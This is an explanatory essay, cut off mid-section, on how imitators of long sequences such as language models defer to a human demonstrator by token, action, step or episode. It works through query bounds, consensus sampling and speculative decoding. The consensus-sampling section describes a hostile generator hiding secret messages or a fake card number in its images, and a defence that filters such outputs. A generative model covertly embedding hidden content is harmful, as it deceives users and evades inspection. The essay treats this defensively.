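# Deferring by token, action, step or episode: how imitators of long sequences ask for human help

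## What does it mean for an imitator to defer, and in what units can it do so?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the imitator learns to make a series of choices by copying a demonstrator who already makes them. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopter flight and robot arms, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also treats text generation by a language model as imitation learning. Because no imitator copies perfectly, some designs let it defer when it is unsure, which means that it withholds its own output and the demonstrator supplies that piece instead.

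The designer of such a system must choose the unit of deferral, which is how much of the sequence it defers at a time. The unit could be a token, which is a word fragment that a language model produces in one pass. It could also be an action, which is a single choice that takes effect in the world, such as sending a message. A step is larger, such as a paragraph or a subtask, and an episode is the largest, covering the whole text or task.

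### One email, four kinds of request

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the example of a sales representative at a software company who emails potential clients. Suppose an imitator has learned from her old emails and is drafting a reply to a client who asked what a licence costs. The reply will be 100 tokens long, with 25 in the first paragraph, 45 in the second and 30 in the last. All of it is routine except the price, which is the 48th token. The representative usually quotes 45 dollars a seat but has sometimes quoted 40, and the imitator cannot tell which she would quote here.

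Products close to this already exist. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) announced drafts that match the tone and style of a user's earlier emails, and lists answering customer inquiries among their uses.

What the representative has to do about the price depends on the unit.

| Unit | What the imitator has written | What the representative does | Tokens she writes |
|---|---|---|---|
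| Token | The 47 tokens before the price | Types "45", after which the imitator carries on | 1 |
| Action (the message) | A full draft, not yet sent | Approves it, or writes the message herself | 0 or 100 |
| Step (the paragraph) | The opening paragraph | Writes the middle paragraph | 45 |
| Episode (the whole email) | Nothing | Writes the email | 100 |

The message and the episode are the same here only because the task is a single email. If the task were to win over the client in a dozen emails, each message would be one action and the episode would be the entire correspondence. Approval also takes less work than deferral proper, since the representative writes nothing unless she rejects the draft. But she must read all 100 tokens, and if the draft is fluent she may not notice that the price was a guess.

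### Policies, prefixes and horizons

In the theory, the imitator and the demonstrator are both policies, which are rules that assign a probability to each available choice in each situation. This description fits the representative because she does not quote the same price every time, even though she could hardly say how often she gives the discount. The imitator's job is to reproduce her habits, including the variation in them. It has reason to ask her when it does not know whether she gives the discount one time in ten or one time in two, but not when it already knows that the rate is one in ten.

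For a writer of text, the situation is the prefix: everything written so far, together with whatever prompted the writing. A language model takes the prefix, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, attaches it and repeats. The probability of the whole email is the product of these conditional probabilities. With x for the client's message and a₁ to a₁₀₀ for the tokens of the reply,

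P(a₁ … a₁₀₀ | x) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × P(a₁₀₀ | x, a₁ … a₉₉).

If the model gives "45" a probability of 0.7 after the first 47 tokens and then gives "dollars" 0.9, the pair has a probability of 0.63. The probability of each later token depends on the figure already chosen. A model that has written "40" will probably go on to mention a discount, so a wrong price can cause errors in the sentences that follow.

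Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, formalize this as imitation learning, with the prefix as the state and the next token as the action. The horizon, written H, is the number of timesteps in an episode. The designer decides what counts as a timestep, so the same email has a horizon of 100 in tokens, 3 in paragraphs and 1 if the whole reply is a single choice. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, describe both ends of this range. Treating the full response as one action, in their words, "changes the decision granularity", but it doesn't change the text.

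Deferring by episode is useless when the work has no natural end. Most theory of imitation assumes that episodes restart, so a learner who ruins one gets another, but Cohen and colleagues object that nobody can restart a relationship with a real client. Their setting has a single history that never resets, so handing over the episode would mean handing the job back for good.

Foster and colleagues distinguish two ways of learning from an expert. Offline, the learner studies a set of finished episodes. Online, the learner acts and the expert notes the right choice at each state, but the learner's own choice has already taken effect. Deferral goes further than either, because the expert's choice replaces the learner's before it takes effect.

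### Abstaining and deferring

Abstaining means only withholding an output, and it doesn't determine what happens next. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) defines abstention in language models as refraining from a definitive answer when the model cannot reliably resolve the question. In the ranking and triage systems of *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), abstention often means falling back on a default ranking or leaving out an automated intervention, with no human involved. Similarly, Google warns Gmail users that a suggested reply may not always be available. When none appears, the user sees an empty box with no request for help.

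Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, distinguished abstaining from deferring with a pair of loss functions. Both penalize the model's errors on the cases it keeps. For each case the model passes up, the loss for abstaining adds a fixed penalty, while the loss for deferring adds a penalty for whatever error the human then makes. In their example, a model that screens for melanoma does badly on one unpigmented form of it. A fixed penalty would teach the model to pass such cases on, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them despite its uncertainty.

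They also proved that the two costs can be made to coincide when the human's error is the same in every case. Pure imitation meets that condition trivially, because the demonstrator's choice is the standard and so by definition she never errs. Even if she quotes a foolish price, that is the price a faithful imitator should quote. If an imitator of long sequences abstains at the 48th token, the 49th has no complete prefix to follow, whereas if it defers, the human supplies the missing token and the imitator can continue writing.

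### How far apart two policies are

The theory repeatedly uses two measures of the gap between imitator and demonstrator. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first policy's probability for an outcome to the second's, with outcomes drawn from the first policy.

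Suppose the representative quotes 45 dollars with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1, while the imitator gives 0.7 and 0.3. An appendix to *Dynamics and Inference for Voter Model Processes* (2022) shows that with only two outcomes, total variation is the difference between the two policies' probabilities for either one. Here it is 0.2. The KL divergence from the representative to the imitator is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12. From the imitator to the representative it is about 0.15, because KL divergence is not symmetric.

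The two measures can rank imitators differently. An imitator that always quotes 45 has a total variation distance of only 0.1 from the representative, half the earlier figure. But its KL divergence, taken from demonstrator to imitator, is infinite, because it gives zero probability to something she does. Total variation suits a designer who wants to limit how much the chance of a bad event can change, while KL divergence is the stricter check for choices the imitator wrongly rules out.

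An imitator cannot compute either number while running, because it does not have the representative's true probabilities, so it has to judge its own ignorance indirectly. For instance, the imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues considers several plausible models of the demonstrator, gives each choice the lowest probability any of them assigns, and defers with the remaining probability.

### Text that can change and actions that cannot

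Adding a token to a draft gives the writer no new information. In the formal model of Rohatgi and colleagues, the next state is the old prefix with the new token appended, so the writer can predict it exactly. Nobody else has seen the draft, and any part of it can still change. Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026) describes users correcting a single line of a draft by instruction, then undoing or redoing the edit. An imitator therefore has some freedom about when to ask for help. If it is writing an email that quotes a price, it can stop at the price and ask, or finish the draft and ask before sending it, though it may then have to rewrite sentences that relied on the wrong figure.

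Sending the email ends that freedom. Mistral's office agent, Work, stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected tool, according to its documentation, *Safety and approvals*. A user can still press stop during an action, but if the action has reached the outside system, the documentation advises the user to "consider it as done". The boundary is therefore between what has taken effect and what has not, and text can be on either side. A chat reply that appears word by word on the client's screen is closer to an action than to a draft.

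An action also returns an observation, and the next choice depends on it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as a system that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. In its example, an agent is submitting receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it may pause to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy. It could not have asked this at the start, because the need to know the cap only emerged when the charge was flagged. Some actions, such as opening a price list, only gather information and change nothing in the outside world. The sales imitator may do better to look up a price before asking for it, provided the price is on a list and not left to the representative's judgement.

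An imitator that commits to several actions at once carries them out without new observations in between. Robot designers do this deliberately in a technique called action chunking. The robot predicts a sequence of actions, carries out the first part, and only then checks its cameras again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the prediction horizon, which is how many actions the system plans, from the execution horizon, which is how many it carries out before checking again. Robots commonly act for half a second to a second between observations. This slows their response to slips and surprises, but robots trained on human demonstrations often do better with a chunk of moderate length than when they check after every action.

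Zeng and colleagues trace most of that benefit to short memory. Typical robot policies see only the last frame or two, while the humans they copy also act on what happened earlier. Executing a whole chunk of actions lets the robot finish a plan that it would otherwise lose track of. When the researchers gave their policies a long enough history, executing chunks without new observations no longer helped, and the policies that observed most often did best. Planning many actions ahead was not the problem, and a system can revise a plan or show it to someone before executing it.

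When an imitator carries out several actions without looking, the harm depends on whether small errors grow or shrink. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At many points in each task, Goyal changed a single action by about as much as a trained policy typically errs, replayed the rest of the chunk unchanged, and measured whether the robot drifted further from its undisturbed path or returned to it. At most points the effect was too small or too noisy to determine a direction. Where the direction was clear, the error grew more often than it shrank. Letting the policy look and replan after every step rarely turned clear growth into clear recovery. Looking helps only if whoever is looking can correct the error, and an imitator trained on smooth demonstrations may have seen few corrections to copy.

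### What the unit changes

The choice of unit affects three quantities. The first is the number of queries, where a query is a single request to the demonstrator. An imitator writing the 100-token email can query up to 100 times if the unit is the token, but only once if the unit is the email.

The choice of unit also changes the error rate. Suppose the imitator writes an email of three paragraphs and a hundred tokens, and gives the price as 40 where the representative would have written 45. The client receives the same wrong price however errors are counted, but the error rate is 1 per cent by token, 33 per cent by paragraph and 100 per cent by email.

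The unit of deferral also affects the value of a label, which is the demonstrator's answer to one query. The label "45" settles one figure but doesn't explain why the client gets no discount. A whole email from the representative might explain this, but it would also contain 99 tokens that the imitator could perhaps have produced unaided, with nothing to mark the one that was missing.

The number of queries is a poor guide to how much work the human does. The human-written share, the portion of the output that the demonstrator produces, can rise as the number of queries falls. If the imitator had doubts about five separate tokens, the representative would answer five queries and write 5 per cent of the email. If the unit were the whole email, she would answer one query and write all of it. Deferring a whole sequence takes more human work the longer the sequence is, and *Learning to Partially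 Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) gives this as its main reason for deferring in parts. Neither measure includes reading, and the representative must read the first 47 tokens before she can sensibly supply the 48th.

Interruptions burden the demonstrator too. Cohen and colleagues mention a 2021 method by Hoque and others, based on the observation that people often prefer answering several questions in a row to answering the same questions spread over a long time. The imitator starts querying when its estimated error rises above a threshold and stops when the estimate falls below a second, lower threshold. The demonstrator answers more queries in total but is interrupted less often.

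## How does the same deferral rule behave on tokens and on whole texts?

Applying the same deferral rule to units of different sizes is the simplest way to see what the unit changes. Researchers have published nearly the same rule in two versions. Both use several models and limit trust in an output to what the least favourable models support. Cohen and colleagues apply the rule to one choice at a time. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies it to complete outputs, such as a whole reply or image.

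### An imitator that acts on the lowest estimate

The imitator of Cohen and colleagues starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model is a policy with a prior weight, which is its plausibility before any evidence comes in. At each timestep the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

w(π | history) ∝ w(π) × ∏ π(aₖ | history before k), over the timesteps k at which the demonstrator chose.

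Here π is a model, w(π) is its prior weight and aₖ is the action at timestep k. A model gains weight when it gave a high probability to what the demonstrator did. The product leaves out the imitator's own choices because they aren't evidence of what the demonstrator would have done. If the imitator counted them, its own actions alone would make it more confident.

Next, the imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps the nth model if its weight is at least α times the total weight of the top n. The designer sets α to a small number. Suppose the sales imitator has four models of the representative, with weights 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. If α is 0.05, it keeps the first three and drops the fourth, because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1.

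For each action, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns. Suppose the three models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 to the representative quoting 45 dollars, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 to her quoting 40. The imitator writes "45" with probability 0.5 and "40" with probability 0.1. These add up to 0.6, and with the remaining probability of 0.4, which Cohen and colleagues call θ, the imitator defers and the representative quotes a price herself.

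A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious. With α at 0.005, it would also keep the fourth model, which has only 1 per cent of the weight. If that model predicted that she would always quote 40, the lowest probability for "45" would drop to zero and θ would rise from 0.4 to 0.9.

If one of the kept models describes the representative correctly, the lowest probability they assign to each price is at most her own probability of choosing it. The imitator therefore never picks a price by itself more often than she would.

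Theorem 2 of the paper gives a lower bound on the probability that this condition holds. The correct model stays among the kept models at every timestep with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the chance of ever dropping the correct model is at most one in a thousand. In practice the designer does not know w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to estimate it. They also assume that the list contains a correct model, which they concede is infeasible in many settings.

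They illustrate the method with an invented travel agency that has three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, the demonstrator sends the booking team four yes-or-no answers about whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic interior. For each client, each answer is "yes" with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes twelve unknown probabilities and 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the demonstrator. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other pattern of tastes more than a hundred times better than the client's own.

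With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator queried the demonstrator an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, over twenty runs of 32,768 timesteps each, and no client quit. About three timesteps in eight bring a request for a restaurant, so the demonstrator handled roughly 4 per cent of those requests. If all the models start with equal weight, Theorem 2 gives a chance of about five in a billion that the imitator ever drops the correct one.

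One run shows how cautious the rule is. At timestep 1,000, the best-supported model gave a probability of 0.222 to one particular combination of four answers for the second client. Another model gave it 0.111. That model had only about a four-millionth of the best model's weight, but this was enough to keep it in the set of models, so the imitator used 0.111. The four answers count as a single action, so the imitator either sends all four or defers all four.

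### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues had a different problem in mind. A generative model could hide a secret message in an image, or a security hole in a long program, in a way that nobody can detect by inspecting the output. Their algorithm, consensus sampling, combines k models of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. It picks a model at random and has it generate a complete output. It then computes the probability that each of the k models gives to that output, and accepts the output with probability

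(average of the s lowest probabilities) ÷ (average of all k probabilities).

Suppose three models give an image probabilities in the ratio 4:5:30, and s is 2. The two lowest values average 4.5 and all three average 13, so the algorithm accepts the image about 35 per cent of the time. The model that gives the image the highest probability may have hidden something in it. If the algorithm rejects the image, it tries a new one, and after R rejections it abstains.

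With R rounds, the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", and the user does not have to supply one. The probability of abstaining is exactly (1 − Z)^R, where Z is calculated by averaging the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to each possible output, then summing these averages over all outputs. More rounds therefore mean fewer abstentions but a weaker guarantee.

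If s is 1 and R is 1, the algorithm produces each text with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it, and abstains with the remaining probability. This is the rule of Cohen and colleagues with the whole text as the action, except that nobody steps in when the algorithm abstains. Z is then the overlap, the probability that all the models share. When s is 1, a single hostile model can force the algorithm to abstain every time by giving every normal text a probability of zero. Kalai and colleagues guard against this by raising s, and Cohen and colleagues do so by using α to drop models that have predicted the demonstrator badly.

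The idea of sampling from what several models share came from work on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, train two models on separate halves of a dataset, so that any one protected work appears in only one half. They take the lower of the two probabilities for each output and rescale the results to sum to one. In their example, each model recites a different memorized text half the time, and the two models otherwise behave identically. The combined model recites neither text, because each has zero probability under the other model. Their method rescales where an imitator would defer, so it always produces an output as long as some output has nonzero probability under both models.

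Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B. Two of their three sources were ordinary samples from the generator. The third used the same generator to hide a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each image, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of its images. Picking a source at random would give a compromised image a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned a compromised image. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts with one round, 23 per cent with two, 10 per cent with three and none with four.

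This was an easy case for a rule applied to whole outputs. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they gave every image the same probability. The hostile source gave probability one to its own image and zero to everything else. Z is therefore about one half, which predicts abstention rates of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 per cent. The observed rates are compatible with these predictions, given only 30 prompts. The test confirms that the mechanism works, but it can't show how much two separately trained models would overlap on an output this long.

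*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces *reliable consensus sampling*, a later variant that never abstains, on the grounds that frequent abstention makes the original less useful. After R failed rounds, the variant shortlists the rejected outputs that had the best chance of acceptance. It returns the one with the highest combined probability under the k − s models that give it the most probability. This adds a term to the risk bound, equal to (1 − Z)^R times the probability that an output chosen this way is unsafe. The term is small if the models overlap well, but if Z is 0.001 and R is 5, the variant would fall back on a rejected output 99.5 per cent of the time. An imitator that can ask a human would do better to defer in those cases.

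### Does overlap shrink with length?

Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the output. They cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues in which even models trained by identical methods overlapped very little on long texts. Small differences are enough to cause this. If one model uses a certain punctuation mark slightly more often than another, each use is weak evidence of which model is writing, and this evidence adds up over a long text.

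They also give a reason the decline could be slower. A good language model adapts to what it has already written. If the first half of a text follows one punctuation convention, the model will probably keep to it, even if it would usually have used the other. Two models might then disagree about which convention to adopt but agree on nearly everything after that, so the disagreement would reduce their overlap once rather than at every comma.

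The argument is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not measure how far it holds for real models. They suggest several ways to increase overlap, such as having large models supply short hints to one small model that writes the text. They also expect more overlap where the answer is tightly constrained, as with a chemical formula or a yes-or-no decision. An email that quotes a price is less constrained than a formula but more constrained than free prose.

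### Why the token rule interrupts more often

The two versions are easiest to compare if both use the same fixed set of models. The token rule takes the lowest probability any model gives each token and defers single tokens, while the whole-text rule takes the lowest probability any model gives the complete text and defers all of it. The proof and worked examples below are direct calculations and do not come from the papers.

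For any text a₁ … a_H and any model j in the set,

∏ₜ minᵢ pᵢ(aₜ | prefix) ≤ ∏ₜ pⱼ(aₜ | prefix),

because every factor on the left is at most the matching factor on the right. This is true of every model j, so it is also true of the model for which the right-hand side is smallest:

∏ₜ minᵢ pᵢ(aₜ | prefix) ≤ minᵢ ∏ₜ pᵢ(aₜ | prefix).

A product of minima is at most the minimum of the products. The product of minima is the probability that the token rule writes this text without help, and the minimum of the products is the probability that the whole-text rule does. Summing each over all possible texts gives the probability that the rule finishes an episode without help. The token rule is therefore at least as likely as the whole-text rule to interrupt the demonstrator at least once.

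The proof requires the set of models to stay fixed only until the first interruption. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues meets this requirement because it changes its weights only when the demonstrator answers a query.

The two sides are equal when the same model gives the lowest probability at every token. They differ when the lowest probability comes from different models at different tokens. The token rule uses the lowest probability at each token, so it gives the whole text a lower probability than any single model would, as if the demonstrator's habits could change from one word to the next.

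### Ten words or sixty-eight

Suppose a text consists of 100 tokens, each either "1" or "0". At every position, one model gives "1" a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.6, regardless of the earlier tokens.

Under the token rule, the lowest probabilities are 0.5 for "1" and 0.4 for "0", which leaves 0.1 for deferral. Over 100 tokens, the imitator makes 10 queries on average, and the human writes those 10 tokens. The chance that the imitator writes the whole text without a query is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000.

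The whole-text rule depends on how closely the two models agree about complete strings. Each model gives the same probability to all strings with the same number of 1s, so we can compare the models using two binomial distributions, one centred on 50 ones and the other on 60. Strings with 56 or more 1s are more likely under the 0.6 model, and the rest are more likely under the 0.5 model. The 0.6 model produces 56 or more 1s about 82.1 per cent of the time, and the 0.5 model does so about 13.6 per cent of the time. The difference, about 0.685, is the total variation distance between the models and also the probability that the rule defers. On average, the imitator therefore makes about 0.7 queries and the human writes about 68 tokens.

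The gap widens as the text gets longer.

| Length in tokens | Token rule: expected queries, and tokens the human writes | Token rule: chance of at least one query | Whole-text rule: chance of deferring | Whole-text rule: expected tokens the human writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99997 | 0.685 | 68 |
| 400 | 40 | Almost 1 | 0.96 | 383 |

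Here the token rule always makes at least as many queries as the whole-text rule, but the human always writes at least as much under the whole-text rule. Under the token rule, the human-written share stays at 10 per cent whatever the length. Under the whole-text rule, it climbs towards 100 per cent as texts get longer, because the two models are more likely to disagree somewhere in a longer text. These figures are for fixed models; a real imitator would learn from the human's answers and query less over time.

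The whole-text rule can reduce the human's work by trying again before deferring, as consensus sampling does. With five rounds instead of one, the chance of deferring on the 100-token text drops from 0.685 to about 0.15. However, the imitator may then produce a given text up to five times as often as the demonstrator would. That increase may be unacceptable if the designer mainly wants rare and harmful texts to stay rare.

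Kalai and colleagues also tested their algorithm on strings of 64 bits. One safe source made each bit a 1 with probability 0.5, and the other did so with probability 0.52. Because the sources differ so little, the whole-text rule would defer on only about 13 per cent of strings, while the token rule would defer at least once in about 73 per cent. But the human would write more under the whole-text rule, averaging about eight bits per string, compared with between one and two under the token rule.

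Suppose instead that the models agree completely on 99 of the 100 tokens and, at the remaining one, give "1" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. Kalai and colleagues describe this kind of case, in which the models differ over a single choice of convention and agree from then on. The email in which only the price is in doubt is similar. Both rules now defer with probability 0.1, so deferring the whole text saves no queries. The human writes 0.1 tokens on average under the token rule and 10 under the whole-text rule.

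The rate of disagreement per token is not enough to predict how often the whole-text rule will defer. Suppose one model never writes "1" and the other writes it one time in ten. The overlap at each token is again 0.9, so the token rule still expects 10 queries in 100 tokens. But the only string that both models can produce has no 1s, so the whole-text rule defers with probability 0.99997, compared with 0.685 before. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) states that, in general, the distances at each position do not determine the distance between whole sequences, even approximately. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (2024) derives the best bound that the separate distances can provide. To know how often an imitator would defer whole emails, a designer has to measure the overlap on whole emails.

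### Corrections from a large model and from a human

Language models already defer to a more reliable model on individual tokens at a large scale, through a technique called speculative decoding that generates text faster. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and a large model then checks them all at once. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) independently developed the same method in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* and made a model of 70 billion parameters 2 to 2.5 times as fast. The small model corresponds to the imitator and the large one to the demonstrator.

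If the small model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the large model accepts the token with probability p/q, or with certainty if p is at least q. The overall chance of acceptance is the lower of p and q, summed over all tokens. This sum is the overlap again, and it equals one minus the total variation distance. *TVP* (2026) concludes that maximizing a drafted token's chance of acceptance is the same as minimizing this distance.

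Leviathan and colleagues measured the overlap for several pairs of models, using ordinary random sampling. It was 0.89 for two small models trained on the same text, 0.74 for two dialogue models with 8 billion and 137 billion parameters, and 0.62 for a translation model and a draft model less than a hundredth of its size. At those rates, 100 tokens would need about 11, 26 and 38 corrections. The worked example's overlap of 0.9 is at the high end for real pairs of models, though two models of the same demonstrator might well be closer to each other than a large model is to a small one.

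Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, proved that the expected number of corrections is the sum of the total variation distances at each token, averaged over prefixes that the large model would write. For simulated sequences of 50 tokens, the formula predicted 16.41 corrections, and the average over several thousand runs converged to that figure. They also proved that no other method of accepting and correcting token by token can reproduce the large model exactly with fewer expected corrections.

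That exactness depends on how the large model corrects rejected tokens. It samples each replacement from a leftover distribution rather than from its usual probabilities. This distribution is p − q wherever the large model's probability p exceeds the small model's probability q, and zero elsewhere, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the large model gives "1" and "0" probabilities of 0.5 each and the small model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The accepted tokens account for 0.5 of "1" and 0.4 of "0". The leftover 0.1 all belongs to "0", so every correction is a "0" and the final output is split evenly, matching the large model's probabilities.

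A human who answers a query does not work this way. She is asked to make the choice as she normally would, and so she writes "1" half the time. With the human at (0.5, 0.5) and the imitator's lowest probabilities at (0.5, 0.4), the result is

- "1": 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55
- "0": 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45

The blend leans towards "1" even though every answer she gave followed her own habits. To remove the bias, she would have to answer "0" to every query. To do that, she would need to know both her own probabilities and the imitator's.

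Leviathan and colleagues describe another way to keep the output exact, which works with a fresh choice. The system divides every acceptance probability p/q by the largest value of p/q over all tokens. In the example that value is 1.25, so the chance of acceptance falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the number of queries doubles. But the calculation again requires the human's true probabilities, and an imitator that had those would have no reason to query her.

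Cohen and colleagues accept this bias, which is limited as long as the correct model is among those the imitator keeps. In that case, the imitator's own contribution to any action's probability is at most the demonstrator's probability for it, and her answers add θ times that probability. The total is therefore at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's probability, so the bias shrinks as queries become rarer. In the example, the limit is 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is exactly the probability of "1".

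The size of the bias over a whole text depends on whether the rule defers by token or by text. In the 100-token example, where the demonstrator's probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) throughout, the token rule tilts every token slightly towards "1", and the finished texts have a total variation distance of about 0.38 from hers. Under the whole-text rule the distance is only about 0.15, because she writes most of the texts entirely herself. A designer who wants texts that match the demonstrator's distribution can get closer by deferring whole texts, but the demonstrator then has to write more than two-thirds of them.

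### Judging several tokens together

The proof that the token rule interrupts more often has a practical counterpart in speculative decoding. In *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding*, Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues (2024) found that the large model could accept more of the small model's draft if it checked a block of tokens jointly instead of one at a time, without changing the final output.

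They explain the gain with a language of two tokens, A and B. The large model gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3, and the small model reverses these. If the small model drafts "AB" and the large model checks it token by token, the large model rejects the A half the time, because the small model writes A twice as often as it should. But over the whole string, the small model's excess of A and shortage of B cancel out. "AB" has a probability of 2/9 under both models, so there is never a reason to reject it.

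Block verification uses this by keeping a running score for the draft, starting at 1. At each token, the algorithm multiplies the score by p/q and caps the result at 1. For "AB", the score falls to 1/2 after the A and returns to 1 after the B, so the large model accepts both tokens. For "BA", the score stays at 1 after the B because of the cap, then falls to 1/2 after the A, so the large model always keeps the B and keeps the A half the time. With drafts of two tokens, the large model accepts 10/9 tokens on average when it checks them one at a time and 11/9 with block verification. An ideal method with access to the probability of every possible string would accept 12/9.

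The gain on real text was smaller. Sun and colleagues tested two of Google's PaLM 2 models on eight tasks, including translation, summarization and school mathematics, with drafts of eight tokens. Each run of the large model produced an average of 3.70 tokens with block verification and 3.41 when it checked tokens one at a time, an improvement of 8.3 per cent. Actual speed rose by 6.5 per cent. The advantage grew with draft length, as one would expect if longer drafts give differences more room to cancel out.

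Thomas, Hidary and Pal (2026), in *Greedy Multi-Path Block Verification for Faster Decoding in Speculative Sampling*, proved that block verification is the best possible method for a single draft, even compared with methods that know the probabilities of all the strings that the small model did not write. It is limited because its output must be an opening stretch of the draft followed by one new token. They then had the small model write several drafts and chose among them, which produced over 30 per cent more tokens per run of the large model than ordinary block verification and cut the time taken by over 15 per cent.

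Block verification separates how much text to judge together from how much to replace, which the token rule and the whole-text rule each treat as one decision. It judges a long stretch together, but if the stretch fails, it keeps the longest opening part that passed and replaces only the next token. An imitator could similarly draft a paragraph, compare its models over the whole paragraph, and defer to a human at the first point where the models diverge and do not come back into agreement. It would have to withhold the draft until the check was complete, so this would not work for actions that take effect one by one. It would also lack the large model's exact probabilities, so it could not guarantee an unchanged output. The PaLM 2 results suggest that joint judgement would spare the human some queries, but probably not many if the imitator checks only a few tokens at a time.

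## How does the unit change the number of questions a human must answer?

An imitator that updates its models after every answer should need the demonstrator less and less, and Cohen and colleagues proved a limit on how many questions it will ask. The unit of deferral enters their formula twice, because smaller units mean more timesteps but fewer possible actions at each.

### A limit on queries

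As before, θ is the probability that the imitator defers at a given timestep, α is the designer's caution setting and w is the prior weight of the correct model of the demonstrator. If |A| is the number of possible actions, Theorem 1 states that

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where the sum runs over all timesteps, without end.

Under the theorem, the imitator can keep asking forever if it asks less and less often. A constant θ of 0.1 would eventually exceed the limit, because every timestep would add 0.001 to the sum. If θ fell as 1/√t, the sum would never exceed 2.7, but the imitator would still make about 200 queries in the first 10,000 timesteps and 2,000 in the first million.

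The cube arises because the imitator learns only when it asks. For a learner who sees the demonstrator's choice at every timestep, the underlying theory bounds the sum of θ². The imitator sees her choice only with probability θ, which adds the third factor of θ.

The expected number of queries in T timesteps is the expected sum of θ, without the cube. Hölder's inequality connects the two: for any T non-negative numbers, Σθ ≤ T^(2/3) × (Σθ³)^(1/3). Applied to Theorem 1, it gives

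expected queries ≤ T^(2/3) × |A|^(1/3) × K, where K = (24/w + 12)^(1/3) / α.

Doubling the amount of work therefore raises the limit by a factor of only 1.59.

### The same texts in bits, tokens and wholes

Suppose an imitator has to write N texts of 500 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A model that assigns probabilities to tokens also assigns them to whole texts and, if the designer encodes each token as 16 bits, to single bits. The same set of models, with the same w and α, can therefore be used whether the unit is a text, a token or a bit.

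| Unit | Timesteps | Possible actions | Limit on expected queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 8,000N | 2 | 504 × K × N^(2/3) |
| Token | 500N | 50,000 | 2,321 × K × N^(2/3) |
| Whole text | N | 50,000^500 | About 10^783 × K × N^(2/3) |

An imitator that defers whole texts can't make more than N queries anyway, and the limit in the last row is higher than N unless there are more than 10^2349 texts, so the theorem gives no useful limit for whole texts. Deferring by bit gives a limit 4.6 times lower than deferring by token, and pieces of two or four bits would lower it a little further, but that isn't a good reason to ask a sales representative about a quarter of a word.

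All these limits are far above what an imitator is likely to need. In the travel agency example, which has 17 possible actions, Theorem 1 allows the cubes to add up to 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the imitator made an average of 487 queries. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether anyone can improve it. Because α must be smaller than w for their other guarantees to hold, the limit on the sum of cubes grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. They suggest starting with a run of demonstrations, so that the correct model has a high weight when deferral begins. This helps if each demonstration contradicts many of the wrong models, but very little if each wrong model differs from the demonstrator at only one timestep.

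The table ranks the units in the reverse order of how likely their rules are to interrupt the demonstrator. A token rule is at least as likely to interrupt as a whole-text rule, and the same proof applies to the bits within a token, so a bit rule is at least as likely to interrupt as either. The limit for bits is low only because of the factor |A|.

### Where the number of actions comes in

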